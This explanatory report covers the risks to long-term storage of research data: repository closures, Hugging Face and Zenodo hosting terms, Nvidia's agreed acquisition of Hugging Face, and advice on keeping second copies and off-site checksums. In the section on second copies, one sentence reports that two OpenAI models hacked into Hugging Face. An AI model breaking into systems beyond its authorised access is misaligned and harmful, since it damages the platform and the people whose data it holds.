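Strecker and colleagues found no public explanation for 120 of the 191 repository closures. For the other 71, the most common reason was that the parent institution had reorganised or considered the repository's job done (37 cases), followed by funding cuts (27). Technical problems caused few closures, and hacking caused only two. Even a repository with enough money can therefore close if a new director has other priorities.

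Only 84 of the closed repositories named another that had taken over their data, and 23 kept some limited access to it themselves. For 90 of them (47%), Strecker and colleagues found neither, so the data may be gone. They relied on public information, however, so some of these repositories may have moved their data without announcing it. In three cases the successor later closed too, and in one of these the researchers could not trace the data further.

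Certificates and permanent identifiers do not guarantee that data will stay available. A repository called BIIACS earned a certificate for good practice in 2013 and committed to keeping its data in perpetuity, but it closed in 2018 and its persistent links no longer work. An identifier keeps working only if somebody updates the address it points to when the data moves.

Most repositories depend on publicly funded organisations, so a government can close a repository without meaning to destroy any data. In early 2025 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) suspended access to the Demographic and Health Surveys, which hold decades of population and health data from more than 90 countries. Gibson and Thaney report that researchers in Malawi lost data that informed HIV treatment for about a million people. The surveys ended when the government shut USAID down, but the contractor that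 ran them has since found outside money to continue them.

Protests by users can sometimes keep a database running too. Strecker and colleagues mention three biology databases whose users campaigned against funding cuts, and all three were still running in 2023. Such campaigns need many organised users, which a small river dataset won't have.

AI adds to the demands on these repositories. Carly Strasser (2026), in *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI*, notes that the work of making data AI-ready falls on repositories that were underfunded long before AI arrived. They also have to handle more automated requests. Zenodo, CERN's general repository, has had to limit these to keep its service usable, according to its blog post *Zenodo performance*.

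### Storing data with a company

Hugging Face can relieve universities of some of these costs. It already has the servers and engineers, and its tools let people inspect a dataset without downloading it. A wider audience also helps preserve data, because anyone who has downloaded an openly licensed dataset can keep sharing it if the original page disappears.

According to *Storage limits*, Hugging Face gives free accounts public storage on a "best-effort" basis, with no guaranteed amount. It recommends that universities buy a subscription if they want guaranteed limits. Since February 2026, according to the company's *Changelog*, paying customers have been able to buy extra public storage, which costs $10 to $12 per terabyte a month.

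Zenodo is a useful comparison because it also accepts data from any field.

| | Hugging Face Hub | Zenodo |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A company that Nvidia has agreed to buy | CERN, an intergovernmental organisation |
| Free public storage | No guaranteed amount | 50 gigabytes per record |
| If you need more | Paid plans and add-ons, with occasional grants | A one-time 100-gigabyte quota, case by case |
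| When owners can delete data | At any time, unless it has a DOI | Freely for 30 days, then only with a reason that staff review |

The Zenodo limits and deletion rules come from OpenAIRE, a European open science organisation. They would be awkward for large datasets. For example, the protein images in the current DREAM contest total almost 700 gigabytes. They would fill 14 ordinary Zenodo records, but a paid Hugging Face account could easily hold them.

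Zenodo's rules are better suited to the scholarly record. According to OpenAIRE, when someone deletes a dataset, a "tombstone" remains in its place. A reader who follows an old citation can tell that the link was correct but the data was withdrawn.

On the Hub, the lock that comes with a DOI restricts the dataset's owner but not Hugging Face. The company's *Terms of Service* (2022) let it change or discontinue any service with or without notice, remove content it has a concern about, and close an account without giving a reason. New terms take effect ten days after the company posts them. The terms generally cap the company's liability to a user of a free service at $50. ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, had recorded no change to these terms by late October 2026.

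Many online services have similar clauses, and Hugging Face would damage its own business if it started deleting popular datasets. Unpopular datasets have less protection. The company asks people to make large uploads as useful to others as possible, and suggests measuring this by, for example, likes and downloads. But a scientific dataset with ten users a year may be the only record of a river before it was dammed.

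Most universities could afford a price rise. A 20-terabyte add-on, enough for Harvard's whole Data.gov archive, costs $2,880 a year on top of a subscription. Even if that price doubled, it would be far less than the cost of employing a curator. A price rise would matter more for very large collections. The Harvard lab has also copied 710 terabytes of Smithsonian data, which would cost about $85,000 a year at $10 per terabyte a month, and doubling the price would add another $85,000.

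### The sale to Nvidia

The Hub may soon change owners. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*). On October 28, the day before the ProtoStar launch, Stan (2026) wrote in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. In early December, Nvidia still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

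Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting rival chips and cloud services. According to DW, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told CNBC that the goal is an independent, neutral platform within Nvidia. Delangue probably means it, but his company's plans have changed quickly before. In 2025, according to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face turned down $500 million from Nvidia, reportedly because it didn't want a single dominant investor, yet a year later it agreed to a single owner.

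The sale could even make free hosting safer. Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of roughly $150 million, so it is unlikely to be buying the company for its subscriptions. An analyst quoted by Deutscher thinks Nvidia wants to see which models and datasets people use to help it plan its chips. If so, Nvidia has a reason to keep the public platform busy and free. But that reason could disappear if its strategy changes, and a university would have no say in the decision.

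### Keeping a second copy

The usual way to protect a dataset is to keep a second copy with another host. How much this helps depends on whether the two hosts could fail for the same reason. Suppose each has a 10% chance of losing the dataset over the next decade. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both copies is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If both hosts rely on the same federal grant and would close without it, the chance stays close to 10%.

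A Hub copy and a Zenodo copy are a fairly good pair, since one depends on a company and the other on European governments. CERN, which hosts Zenodo, has existed since 1954 and has experiments planned for more than 20 years ahead, according to Zenodo's *Infrastructure* page. Two accounts on the Hub, or two archives that rent space from the same cloud company, would be a poor pair. Even Harvard's rescue of public data appears to use a commercial host, since the file address on the Library Innovation Lab's *Archive of data.gov* (2024) is in the format of Amazon's storage service.

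The university should also keep its checksums away from both hosts. In July 2026, OpenAI said that two of its AI models had hacked into Hugging Face, according to DW. An intruder who can alter a dataset may also be able to alter the checksums stored with it, but not a list on the university's own computers.

Finally, maintaining the copies has to be part of someone's duties and pass to a successor when that person leaves. For the river dataset, this might mean spending an hour or so each year opening both copies, comparing them with the list and updating the links if either host has moved the files. Without these checks, the university may only find out that its second copy is broken after it has lost the first.
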